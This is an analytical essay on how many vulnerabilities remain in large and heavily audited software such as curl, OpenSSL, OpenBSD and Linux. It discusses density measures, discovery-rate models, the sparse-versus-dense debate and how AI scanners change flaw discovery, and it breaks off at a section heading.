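# Remaining vulnerabilities in large software systems and in heavily audited open-source projects, and where AI finds them

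## What is compared and how remaining flaws are counted

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break its security, for instance to read another person's files or take control of their machine. Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C, and large programs have always had vulnerabilities. Operating systems (Linux, OpenBSD), web browsers (Firefox) and databases (PostgreSQL) range from about a million lines of code to more than thirty million, and much of that code has had little security review. Some smaller projects have been reviewed heavily. Two of the best known are curl, a tool and library that other programs use to move data over the internet, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts connections. Both are open source, meaning that anyone may read the code, and specialists have examined both closely for years.

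AI models can now search source code for vulnerabilities, and the number they find varies widely between projects. In May 2026, a scan of curl with Anthropic's AI model Mythos led to one confirmed vulnerability, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, a post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. This result could mean that the model was weak or that curl had few flaws left. Telling which requires some idea of how many flaws were there to find, and of how that number depends on a program's size, complexity, age and past review.

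### Bugs, vulnerabilities and CVEs

A bug is any programming error, whether or not it affects security. If a download tool's progress bar sticks at 90 per cent after the file has arrived, the tool has a bug, but no attacker gains from it. A bug that makes the tool send a password to the wrong server is also a vulnerability. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) adopts the definition that a vulnerability "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Policies differ between owners. Spring's example is a DNS server, which translates website names into internet addresses. Answering queries from any stranger is correct behaviour for a public server but a security failure for one that an office runs for its own staff.

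The line between vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs is also hard to draw in practice. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl's maintainers 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers initially classed five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs, and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The maintainers had just tightened their criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities, so the same 45 reports might well have produced a higher count a year earlier.

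Engineers also sort vulnerabilities by mechanism. A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory it should not. Such flaws are common in C and C++, where the programmer manages memory by hand. In October 2026, curl fixed a serious one called a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already freed. The library keeps a record in memory for each transfer and frees that memory when the transfer ends. If a malicious server cut off an upload at the right moment, curl freed the record but kept a pointer holding its address. Data that the server sent next could land in the same memory, and curl, following the old pointer, could then run code of the attacker's choosing.

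A logic flaw lets a program do something its security rules forbid without any memory error or crash. In one example from curl's vulnerability records, an application logs in to one proxy (a relay server between the user and the wider internet) and then switches to a second proxy for its next transfer, and curl sends the second proxy the first proxy's login header. By November 2026, curl's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for that year, and Stenberg attributes only 14 of them to mistakes that a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented.

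Neither kind matters much unless an attacker can reach it. A program's attack surface is the set of parts that an attacker's input can reach. For curl, this includes the code that handles a server's replies, since a user may connect to a hostile server. Much of an operating system's code lies outside the attack surface of any one machine. For example, sk notes in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* that much of Linux's hardware support sits in modules that load only when the matching device is present.

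A plain count of vulnerabilities counts a serious flaw the same as a trivial one. Severity ratings add a judgement of how much harm a flaw could do and how hard it is to exploit. Many organisations use CVSS, a formula that gives a score from 0 to 10. curl's team does not believe in the formula and instead rates flaws low, medium, high or critical. It rated the use-after-free "high" rather than "critical" because a working attack needs a lot of luck. The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, the memory layout, which differs between versions of Linux, has to suit the attacker, and the payload has to fit in around 23 bytes. Even so, it was only the third flaw rated "high" since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

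Most such counts rest on CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. curl assigns the CVE numbers for its own code, but it cannot simply decline to list a real vulnerability, because the catalogue has an appeals process and Stenberg expects that another body would then issue the entry. One entry may cover many flaws, and a flaw that a developer fixes without noticing its effect on security gets no entry. A project can also advertise a much narrower count. OpenBSD claims on its home page "Only two remote holes in the default install", which excludes attacks by someone already logged in and flaws in any service that the owner has to switch on.

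### How people search code

An audit is a deliberate search of code for vulnerabilities, by people or tools. Every method of searching has its blind spots.

The oldest way to find flaws is to read the code. In most large projects a second programmer reads each change before it goes in, and OpenBSD's developers also reread old code as a matter of policy. Reading is good for finding logic flaws because a person can see what the code ought to do. But reviewers tire, and a reviewer who looks only at the changed lines can miss a conflict with code in another file. By 2026 about 1,500 people had contributed code to curl, yet that year the project fixed a flaw that dated from version 7.7, released on 22 March 2001. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the flaw was in how curl reuses an open connection and could let an application bypass authentication.

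A static analyser checks source code against rules for known kinds of error, without running the code. Coverity Scan, a free static analysis service for open-source projects, has covered curl since 2007. Such tools do not tire, but they find only errors that somebody has written a rule for, and they usually have no information about the code's purpose. They can also miss code for platforms and settings that the developers do not build. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* lists, among the advantages of AI tools over static analysers, that they can check code for platforms on which curl's team cannot run its other analysers, and can compare the code with the specification of the network protocol it implements.

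Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. It works very well on memory-safety flaws, which tend to crash a program or set off a memory checker. It is almost useless against the proxy flaw, because curl sends the wrong header and keeps running. A fuzzer also tests only the code that its inputs reach, so a function that runs under one odd combination of settings may never be tested. Hand-written tests fill part of the gap (the small database SQLite has 590 times as much test code as program code), but they check only cases that somebody thought of.

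Projects and companies pay for searches too. In a paid audit, specialists examine the code for a limited time and within an agreed scope, and their findings describe the code as it stood then. curl published its fifth external audit in the autumn of 2026, while its developers were making about eleven changes a day. A bug bounty pays outsiders for each vulnerability they report. They choose where to look, so famous targets and flaws that pay well get more attention. They seldom report where they looked and found nothing.

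That last habit makes it hard to measure scrutiny, the total search effort a piece of code has received relative to its size. People and AI tools probe curl every day, and Stenberg admits that the project cannot say how many there are or who they are. Mathematical proof, which computer scientists call program verification, would avoid the problem, at least for the properties it covers. Spring notes that no general-purpose method exists and that verification is easier when programmers write the proof together with the program, but almost none of the software compared here was written that way.

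### Known density and remaining density

Let S be the size of a program in thousands of lines. Let N be the number of flaws ever present in its current code, and K the number of those that people have found. Then:

- known density = K / S
- remaining density = (N − K) / S

The detection rate, K / N, is the share of the flaws present that all searching so far has found. Defenders want to know the remaining density, but published statistics nearly always give the known density, and the two can rank programs in opposite orders. Suppose two programs of 100,000 lines each started with 200 flaws, and searchers have found 150 in the first and 20 in the second. The first looks more than seven times worse by known density, at 1.5 flaws per thousand lines against 0.2, but its remaining density is lower, at 0.5 against 1.8.

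The example works only because it assumes a value for N, which nobody ever observes. A search that finds nothing may mean that no flaws remain, or that the method could not detect the ones that do. Nor can any algorithm compute N for every program. Spring cites Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Containing no vulnerability is such a property.

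Developers do see flaws reported years after they entered the code. A vulnerability's lifetime runs from its entry into the code to its fix. A related figure, its age when reported, is long even in curl. In *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025), the median age is six to seven years and the average about eight, and twelve of the flaws had been in the code for more than twenty years. Until they were reported, these flaws counted toward N but not K. N also changes as new code adds flaws and as maintainers revise what they consider a vulnerability.

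A tool's own statistics do not solve this problem. Coverity Scan publishes reference values for defect density, taken from a 2013 report, such as 0.5 defects per thousand lines for open-source projects of 100,000 to 499,999 lines. It counts only the defects that its own platform identifies, and a defect is not necessarily a vulnerability.

curl's own record shows how badly a simple density can mislead. In May 2026 the project had published 188 CVEs and had about 176,000 lines of C, blank lines left out. Dividing 188 by 176 gives 1.07 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines. That looks like a poor result for a project that takes more care than most. A program that nobody had ever searched would score zero.

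The known density of vulnerabilities depends partly on how much people search for them. *A curl 2025 review* (2025) reports that the project published nine CVEs in 2025. In the first ten months or so of 2026, it confirmed 81 vulnerabilities. The number rose because researchers with AI tools began to send in reports by the hundred; the code cannot plausibly have become nine times worse in a year. The total stood at 215 in September, and Stenberg announced another 22 for the release of 14 October. If the line count is unchanged, the known density is now about 1.35, up by a quarter since May, although each fix made the code safer.

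Those 49 extra flaws also give a rough minimum for how many remained in May. Some may be in code written later, but given the usual age of curl flaws, most were probably already there. If all of them were, the remaining density in May was at least 49 / 176, or 0.28 flaws per thousand lines. The record provides no upper limit.

A second fault in the 1.07 figure is that it divides the 188 CVEs from curl's whole history by the size of its code on one day, 176,000 lines. The first release under the name curl, in March 1998, had 3,300 lines, and developers have since rewritten the code so often that the average line has gone through 4.14 versions. A flaw in a line since deleted belongs in neither N nor K as defined above, so 188 is too high a K for today's code, by an unknown amount.

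One could instead divide by all the lines ever written. If each of curl's 176,000 current lines has been written 4.14 times on average, the total is about 729,000 lines, and 188 CVEs come to 0.26 per thousand. This is also crude, because the 4.14 seems to come from the "added lines per line" series on curl's *Project status dashboard*, which would normally count a one-character edit as a whole new line. The same CVEs therefore come to 1.07 per thousand current lines or 0.26 per thousand lines ever written, and neither rate measures the flaws that remain.

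### How large the programs are

Even measuring S takes some care. In June 2026, sk measured a test version of Linux 7.2 with four tools. Counting every line in every file gave 43.2 million. Leaving out comments, blank lines and files that are not source code gave about 32.4 million, which would make any density a third higher. One popular tool, cloc, missed about 2.1 million lines because it does not recognise the files in which Linux describes hardware. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) attributes the 43 million figure to cloc, but sk's run of cloc gave 40.4 million.

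Firefox is harder still because it mixes dozens of languages. Debian, a version of Linux that publishes line counts for the software it packages, lists 7.6 million lines of C++, 6.7 million of JavaScript and 3.8 million of C for Firefox 148. Debian's total for all languages is about 20.9 million, with no entry for Rust. Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects, counts 32.7 million lines of code in Firefox, including 3.9 million of Rust and 4.5 million of HTML. The best breakdown for OpenBSD is in *What's in OpenBSD 7.7?*, which covers the whole source tree, including comments.

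| Program | Size in lines | What the count includes | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl (May 2026) | 176,000 | C code, without blank lines | *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* |
| SQLite 3.42.0 (2023) | 155,800 | C code of the library only, without comments, blank lines or tests | SQLite |
| OpenSSL 3.6.1 | 652,000 of C, 248,000 of Perl | Whole source package | Debian |
| PostgreSQL 18.3 | 995,000 of C, 128,000 of SQL | Whole source package | Debian |
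| OpenBSD 7.7 | 20.5 million | Every line of the system's source tree, bundled tools included | *What's in OpenBSD 7.7?* |
| Firefox | 32.7 million | Code in 47 languages, without comments or blank lines | Open Hub |
| Linux 7.2 (test version) | 32.4 million | Code in all languages, without comments or blank lines | sk |

The rows are useful for little more than order-of-magnitude comparisons. Linux is about 180 times the size of curl. Applying curl's rate of 1.07 vulnerabilities per thousand lines to Linux's 32.4 million lines gives almost 35,000 vulnerabilities, but that estimate can't be trusted because the two codebases have been treated very differently.

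### Audited and unaudited code

Auditing is a matter of degree. Every program in the table has had some scrutiny, but none has had every line examined by every method. Security specialists have reviewed parts of Linux, Firefox and OpenBSD as thoroughly as anything in curl, while other parts of these systems have had little attention from anyone but the people who wrote them.

A single flaw density for OpenBSD, whose developers are known for strict review, averages over very different kinds of code. *What's in OpenBSD 7.7?* counts 9.70 million lines in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Graphics drivers account for 6.58 million of those, and code for AMD's graphics hardware alone for 5.81 million. Part of such a driver is lists of constants, which give an attacker little to use. The register definitions in Linux's AMD driver, which list hardware addresses and settings, are mostly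 generated data, according to sk. Without the graphics drivers, the OpenBSD kernel has 3.1 million lines, so the same number of flaws gives about three times the density if the flaws lie outside those drivers. The network code, which an attacker can reach remotely, has presumably had far more scrutiny per line than a driver for one company's graphics cards.

Similarly, drivers made up more than half of Linux's code in January 2025, according to Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*.

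Even a heavily audited project has not been audited completely. OpenSSL had 473,000 lines of C in version 3.0.17, by Debian's count, and has 652,000 in version 3.6.1. An audit of the older version does not cover the lines added since. curl grows more slowly, but its library now has 312 options that an application can set, and they interact. Stenberg complains that many of the newer reports come from AI models that try sequences and combinations of options hardly anyone would use. Such a combination may never have been tested, even if the code behind each option has been tested for twenty years.

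## Theory: whether searching uses up the supply of flaws

Each time curl's maintainers fix a vulnerability, one fewer remains in the code. Whether that makes users noticeably safer depends on how many are left and how hard they are to find. Security specialists have argued about this for more than twenty years, usually by asking whether vulnerabilities are "sparse" or "dense".

### Sparse or dense

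In 2014 Americans were debating whether the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, should report the vulnerabilities it found or keep them for attacks. The security writer Bruce Schneier thought the answer depended on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, every fix improves security, because defenders can find and remove most of them. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese agencies will mostly find different ones, and a fix barely slows the next attacker. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2014) judged that they are probably plentiful, but still wanted the government to fix almost all of those it found, because some flaws are much easier to find than others, so two searchers often find the same one. For example, Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days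 of each other.

Dan Geer, the security chief of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, told the Black Hat conference in August 2014 that removing one vulnerability from six is a real improvement, but removing one from six thousand "has no detectable value". He proposed that the US government buy every vulnerability on the market, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them all. He argued that this would work if vulnerabilities were sparse "or even merely numerous", but would only raise costs for taxpayers and software suppliers if they were dense. Geer (2014), in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, reposted the passage, including his view that vulnerabilities are scarce enough for the plan to succeed. His one reservation was that colleagues were seeing web applications of more than two gigabytes that only a machine could have written,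 and he could not say in which direction flaws in machine-written code would change his analysis.

Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) takes a third position, that flaws are sparse in heavily searched programs, such as OpenSSL or Google's Chrome browser, but the world has so much code, changing so fast, that the total never runs down. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much software to count, since Geer's market would have to cover all of it and curl's maintainers only need to know about curl.

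The argument resumed in 2026, when Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Some commentators took this as a sign that the supply of flaws is endless. mtslive replies in *Cybersecurity after Mythos* that a thousand such flaws would have been better evidence of that, and that finding one suggests the opposite. Neither inference is safe unless we know what share of existing flaws the search detects. For example, a search that detects one flaw in a thousand will typically find one if there are a thousand.

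### Hard flaws outlast easy ones

Geer's subtraction treats all flaws alike. In 1999, Brady, Anderson and Ball worked out what happens when flaws differ widely in how easily testers find them. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied the result to security in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002).

We can give each flaw a rate, λ, which is the chance that a small amount of search effort finds it, divided by that amount. If we measure effort in team-years, a flaw with λ = 0.5 takes two team-years to find on average, and one with λ = 0.001 takes a thousand. Such a wide range is plausible because a flaw may appear only under several conditions at once, and the probabilities of those conditions multiply. If a flaw appears only on one platform in ten, with one combination of options in a thousand and one server reply in a thousand, a random test triggers it once in ten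 million tries.

Now assume that the rates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. As many flaws take between one and two team-years to find as take between two and four, or between 512 and 1,024. The number of flaws per unit of λ is then c/λ, where c is a constant that depends on the program. The discovery rate follows in four steps:

1. After effort t, a flaw with rate λ is still undiscovered with probability e^(−λt).
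2. Each flaw originally present therefore adds λe^(−λt) to the expected number of discoveries per team-year.
3. Multiplying by the number of flaws at that rate, c/λ, cancels the λ and leaves ce^(−λt).
4. Adding up over all values of λ from zero upwards gives ∫ ce^(−λt) dλ = c/t.

The discovery rate falls as c/t, where t is the total effort so far and c is a constant. Integrating this rate from t₁ to t₂ gives c ln(t₂/t₁) new flaws, so the total found grows as c ln t. Doubling the total effort always adds c ln 2, or about 0.69c, new flaws, however much searching came before.

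Suppose c is 43.3, so that each doubling yields 30 flaws, and that one team searches at a steady pace. The table compares this program with one whose flaws are all equally hard to find. The second program has 60 flaws left after year 1, and the team finds half of the remaining flaws each year.

| Period | Flaws found if difficulty spreads evenly on a log scale | Flaws found if all are equally hard |
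|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Years 3–4 | 30 | 22.5 |
| Years 5–8 | 30 | 7 |
| Years 9–16 | 30 | 0.5 |

The second program has almost no flaws left by year 8. Searching the first still turns up about three flaws in year 16, and the average effort needed to find the next one grows in proportion to the effort already spent.

The number of flaws left in the first program depends on how hard the hardest ones are to find. If each of these would take about a million team-years, about 570 flaws remain after year 1 and about 450 after year 16. Fifteen years of work have removed only a fifth of them, which looks like Geer's dense case. But an attacker who spends one team-year on the code would find 30 flaws on average after year 1 and only 2.6 after year 16, so the code has become about eleven times harder to attack even though most of its flaws are still there.

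In the model, two agencies are also less likely to find the same flaws the longer a program has already been searched. If two rival agencies each spend one team-year on the first program after year 1, without sharing results, each finds about 41 per cent of what the other finds. If they start after year 16, the overlap is about 6 per cent. Fixing a flaw in a heavily searched program therefore seldom removes one that a rival already knows about, unless the rivals can search much harder than anyone did before.

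Searchers cannot easily tell from their own results how many flaws are left. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, describes a method from wildlife biology called removal-capture. A biologist catches frogs for a fixed time, removes them, and later hunts again for the same time. The biologist then uses the drop in the catch to estimate how many frogs the pond held at the start. If the two catches are n₁ and n₂, the estimate is n₁²/(n₁ − n₂), so the catches of 78 and 57 in Geer's example give about 290 frogs. The method assumes that each hunt catches the same fraction of the frogs present, which is false if the frogs that are easiest to catch are caught first.

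In the program with widely varying flaws, the team finds about 17.5 in year 3 and 12.5 in year 4. Removal-capture would give an estimate of 60 flaws left at the start of year 3, when the true number was about 540. Between years 3 and 14 the team would find 84, more than the estimated total. The estimate based on years 15 and 16 would then be that another 46 remained, so a project could believe for a decade that it was nearly finished.

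Anderson used the c/t law to ask whether publishing source code helps attackers. Suppose that hiding the code makes every search k times slower. Attackers then search at 1/k of the speed, but defenders have also done only t/k of effective searching, so the attackers' discovery rate is (1/k) × c/(t/k), which equals c/t. In this idealised case, hiding the code doesn't change how fast attackers find flaws.

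A faster tool matters even if it arrives late. If a tool makes searching 16 times faster after year 16, an attacker can do as much in one year as the defenders did in 16. The attacker then finds 30 flaws instead of 2.6, unless the defenders have run the tool first. As a rough estimate, the same formula implies that curl's ninefold jump in 2026 would have taken at least nine times the effort of 2025 if the search method had stayed the same.

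All of this assumes the even logarithmic spread. If very hard flaws are more common than that spread implies, the rate of discovery falls more slowly than c/t, and in an extreme case it hardly falls at all. Eric Rescorla reported roughly steady discovery in some early data, which the next section discusses. The spread must also end somewhere, because a finite program cannot contain endlessly harder flaws. Once searchers reach the hardest ones, discoveries dwindle to nothing.

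### New code refills the stock

So far the program has stood still while people searched it. In practice developers keep changing it, and the remaining flaws behave like water in a bath with the tap running. Let a be the number of flaws that new code adds each year, d the number that developers fix, and f the fraction of fixes that create a new flaw. Then:

- yearly change in the stock = a + fd − d

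Faulty fixes are a risk, and an AI-generated report proposed one to curl. If a is zero and f is below one, each round of fixes shrinks the stock of flaws, so a program that stops changing eventually runs out of them. If a is above zero, the stock settles at the level where fixes remove flaws as fast as new ones appear.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all flaws are equally easy to find and that searchers find 10 per cent of those present each year. New code adds 20 flaws a year, and one fix in twenty creates another. The number of flaws settles at about 210, and developers fix about 21 a year. If searchers instead find 20 per cent a year, discoveries and fixes jump to about 42 in the first year, then fall back to about 21 a year as the number of flaws halves to about 105.

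This weakens a test that Geer proposed. He suggested that if the rate of patches for a large body of code stayed roughly constant, flaws might be too dense to deplete. But a constant rate could equally come from a small stock of flaws that new code refills. The age of flaws when they are found helps distinguish the two cases. In the example, searchers find flaws at an average age of ten years at the lower search rate and five years at the higher one. In curl the average is about eight years, so much of what people find there must be old flaws rather than products of recent changes.

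Schneier (2026) now expects the rise and fall in this example to occur across the industry. Microsoft's monthly updates fixed a record 570 vulnerabilities in July 2026, about 620 in August and roughly 972 in September. Schneier attributes the rise to AI and predicts that the numbers will keep growing as the models improve, then shrink as the models run out of flaws to find. He does not know how high the numbers will go or how fast they will fall. This view is more optimistic than his 2014 position, though in April 2026 his *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* still listed the abundance of vulnerabilities among the unknowns. Microsoft's counts cover a great deal of software, so they cannot show whether any one program is close to running out of flaws. A fall in the counts would not prove that no flaws were left either, since AI models may also write more of the new code and add flaws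 of their own.

### New kinds of search

A flaw's λ depends on the search method as well as on the flaw. For curl's proxy flaw, λ is close to zero under ordinary fuzzing, but a person or an AI model that reads the code and knows what the login header is for might find the flaw in an afternoon.

A project can therefore look nearly free of flaws when only one method has found most of what it can. Suppose a program began with 100 memory-safety flaws and 100 logic flaws, and years of fuzzing have removed 90 of the first kind and none of the second. The fuzzers now find little, but an AI model that detects half of the remaining flaws of each kind would find five memory-safety flaws and 50 logic flaws in the same code. In terms of the c/t law, t starts again from near zero for every flaw that the older methods could not detect. Each new method should bring a burst of discoveries followed by a decline,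 and the size of the burst depends mostly on how different the method is from earlier ones.

Older methods could have found some of the flaws that AI finds, but at too high a cost. The 2014 Slashdot post *Bug Bounties Don't Help If Bugs Never Run Out* argues that paying the right people $10 million to look would always turn up another vulnerability in the Apache web server. It calls the lowest sum for which this is true the "infinite bug threshold". Below that threshold, the number of flaws that anyone can find is finite and manageable.

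The c/t law gives a slightly different result for a program whose code doesn't change. Each flaw costs more to find than the last, so a fixed budget per flaw is eventually too small to find another. Suppose searchers stop when the next flaw would cost more to find than it is worth to them, and AI then cuts the cost of searching to a tenth. They will resume searching until total effort is ten times as large, which in the earlier example yields about 100 more flaws (43.3 × ln 10), and then stop again. A later section covers fuzzing experiments that measure how steeply these costs rise in practice.

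By reducing the labour of searching, AI also changes how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, calls the old situation "sparse sampling" because each side looks at a small part of the attack surface, and critical vulnerabilities remain abundant because labour is scarce. He expects AI to move both sides to dense sampling, where they search much more of the same code. The earlier model also predicts more overlap. On code that has had sixteen years of searching, two rival teams with one team-year each overlap by 6 per cent in the flaws they find. If AI lets each do sixteen years' worth of work, the overlap rises to 41 per cent, and a defender's fix becomes much more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker has also found. Chauvin thinks this will eventually favour defence, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches reach users too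 slowly.

### Arguments that the supply is unlimited

The c/t law does not determine how large the supply of flaws is. Two papers claim to settle the question mathematically, and both conclude that vulnerabilities are in some sense endless.

Spring starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory) and every input, whether the machine will eventually stop. Spring imagines a function v that takes a program, an input and the number of a state in the program's run, and gives 1 if the state is secure and 2 if it is not. Defining v requires knowing how many states the run has, and that number is finite only if the program stops. Computing v would therefore solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can compute v.

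The proof rules out a general method for listing insecure states, but it gives very little information about how many there are. The same reasoning works if v marks states as even or odd, or if every state of every program is secure. A person could check by hand the run of a program that prints one word and stops, and Spring accepts that v can exist for a particular program that someone has watched halt on a particular input. Undecidability limits what one algorithm can do for all programs, and some of those programs could still have no flaws.

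Spring gives two reasons why the halting problem still matters for real computers, even though their finite memory means it does not strictly apply to them. A program connected to a network or a keyboard can go on reading and writing indefinitely, which makes a Turing machine's endless tape a fair model. And even an isolated program that may use 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10^8,428,839,878 possible states, far too many to check in advance, given that cryptographers already consider a search through 10^77 possibilities hopeless.

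Spring's argument is weakest where it moves from the number of states to the number of flaws. Heartbleed let an attacker read a server's memory in any of an astronomical number of states, but it was one flaw, and checking a message's length fixed it. Spring notes that a single CVE usually covers a whole set of equivalent states. He also gives an example of proof shrinking the search. A loop over a one-kilobyte array has 2^8192 possible memory states, and one logical statement of a couple of dozen characters can cover them all. He replies that such proofs deal with particular properties, that the remaining interactions are still too many to check, and that a program can implement a bad design perfectly. These are good reasons to expect undiscovered flaws in nearly any large program, but they do not establish Spring's conclusion that there is always another one.

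He ends by asking whether defenders can make the next vulnerability so hard to find that attackers no longer think it worth the effort. The theory is not enough to answer this, because the answer depends on discovery rates and on how quickly new code adds flaws that are easy to find.

*Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) presents a program whose number of vulnerabilities can grow without limit. The "Vulnerability Factory" is 622 lines of C and begins with eleven functions, each containing one classic flaw. Every time it runs, it writes a new source file with five more flaws, compiles the file as a separate library and adds one to a counter. After k runs there are 11 + 5k vulnerabilities, so a thousand runs give 5,011.

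The proof requires these vulnerabilities to be distinct. Each new library has different buffer sizes and numerical limits, so an attack on one would have to be modified to work on another, and a programmer can fix any library without changing the others. Under the paper's interpretation of the CVE rules, each flaw would qualify for its own entry.

One objection is that all the copies of a flaw share one cause, the template from which the factory writes them. The paper answers that the CVE rules also count by component, and that OpenSSL and its offshoot LibreSSL routinely get separate entries for the same kind of bug. Another objection is that studying a machine built to produce flaws teaches us nothing about the mistakes of ordinary programmers. The paper answers that it only needs to show that the flaws exist, and that where a flaw came from does not affect the count. A third objection is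 that the counter in the C program has a maximum, which caps the total at about 10.7 billion, but the mathematical version of the factory has no such cap.

These answers are adequate for the theorem, but the theorem has little bearing on curl. The factory's total number of flaws is infinite because its code grows with each run, while the number of flaws per thousand lines levels off. Correcting the five templates would prevent all later flaws. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos write that their result "resolves the dense-versus-sparse debate", but they also concede that people may be able to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered program, which matters more to that program's maintainers than the theorem does.

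### What a bounded program can run out of

At any moment a program is a finite text, so it has a finite number of flaws that someone could fix separately, but estimating that number realistically is much harder than proving that it is finite. Geer (2019), who still treated "sparse or dense" as an open question, started from 40 bugs per thousand lines and, to be on the safe side, assumed that 1 per cent of bugs are vulnerabilities. That gives 0.4 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, or about 70 for curl's 176,000 lines. By October 2026, the curl project had published or announced 237, so the estimate looks too low to be called safe, even allowing for flaws in deleted lines.

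Defenders can make a program much safer without removing every flaw, because attackers can use only some of them. Suppose a program has 500 flaws left, of which 50 are in code that an attacker can reach and six of those are serious. Fixing one of the six removes a sixth of the serious flaws within reach, as in Geer's example of six take away one, even though 499 flaws remain in the program. curl's record fits this pattern, since its team has rated very few of its recent flaws "high".

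Figures on real attacks support the same conclusion. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite estimates that attackers have exploited between 2.6 and about 6 per cent of known vulnerabilities. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed 1,484 exploited vulnerabilities in its catalogue at the end of 2025, out of more than 200,000 published CVEs. But these shares are a poor guide to how many flaws attackers could exploit. Building a working attack took a median of 22 days in a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, so attackers have concentrated on widely used software and left most flaws alone. If AI makes attacks easier to build, attackers may start using flaws they previously ignored. They can also sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

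The number of serious, reachable flaws can therefore grow without any change to the code. It can also become very small in a program that developers change slowly and search by every method available. Schneier calls code without vulnerabilities "an impossible goal", but he thinks AI tools could leave new code with none that are easy to find.

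## Discovery records: whether code gets safer with age and review

Most open-source projects keep their code in a version control system, which records when each line was changed. After developers fix a flaw, researchers can use these records to work out when the faulty lines were added. By dating enough flaws, they can see whether the same body of code yields fewer of them as it ages. Several groups have tried this since the early 2000s and reached different conclusions.

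### Two early answers

The first of these studies was part of an argument about whether to publish flaws at all. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), pointed out that publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, while many owners are slow to install the fix. Let D be the damage from attacks after publication, E the extra damage if attackers find the flaw first and exploit it secretly, and r the chance that they would have found it on their own. Publishing then reduces the expected damage only if:

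- r × (D + E) > D

If secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, r has to be above 91 per cent. This again depends on whether flaws are sparse or dense, because r can be high only if the program is running out of them. Rescorla therefore looked for a falling rate of discovery.

The data came from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, as it stood in May 2003. Rescorla dated each flaw by the release of the earliest version it affected, and 1,391 flaws had usable dates. For four programs, he fitted a straight line to the number of flaws reported in each quarter after release.

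| Program | Released | Flaws | Trend (flaws per quarter, each quarter) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if the true rate were constant, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-values for all four programs are well above that. Rescorla also grouped the flaws by the year in which they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

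He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate, which is a much weaker claim than saying the rate was constant. Red Hat 7.0 averaged about 4.6 reports a quarter, and the fitted line falls from about eight a quarter to fewer than two in under three years. That would be a large improvement if real, but 51 flaws are too few to distinguish it from chance.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), answered Rescorla with a study of OpenBSD, which they chose because its developers had long put security first. If even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. (They report that Rescorla found a decline in Red Hat 6.2, an older version not in the table above.)

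"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" combines flaws listed on OpenBSD's own security page with those in four public databases, and traces each flaw to the version where it first appeared through a manual search of old source code. The data cover 15 versions, from the release of version 2.3 in May 1998 to November 2005. Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in version 2.3, and the paper calls these "foundational". The table below groups the paper's six-monthly figures into three periods of about two and a half years.

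| Period | Foundational flaws fixed | Newer flaws fixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1998 to late 2000 | 39 | 12 | 51 |
| Late 2000 to spring 2003 | 33 | 23 | 56 |
| Spring 2003 to November 2005 | 15 | 18 | 33 |

Foundational flaws became much rarer, and Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence for the decline. The total number of flaws did not fall over the first five years, because new code kept adding more.

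But new code doesn't explain the disagreement with Rescorla, since he also held the code fixed by studying single versions. OpenBSD may actually have improved faster because its developers habitually reread old code. Rescorla also dated flaws less precisely, because people who report a flaw often check only recent versions.

Even in OpenBSD the improvement was slow. The median foundational flaw lasted at least 2.6 years after the release of version 2.3, although the developers had carried out an extensive audit before version 2.2. They repaired many flaws during that audit without reporting them, and at least 87 others got past it. Nobody recorded how many flaws the audit removed, so its detection rate is unknown.

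Old code also still made up most of the system in version 3.7, where at least 61 per cent of the lines were unchanged since version 2.3. That is about the same as the foundational share of the flaws (62 per cent). In the kernel's central directory, 15 of 17 flaws were foundational, many of them in the code that handles signals, the messages that tell a running program to stop or respond to an event.

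### Fewer flaws or less searching

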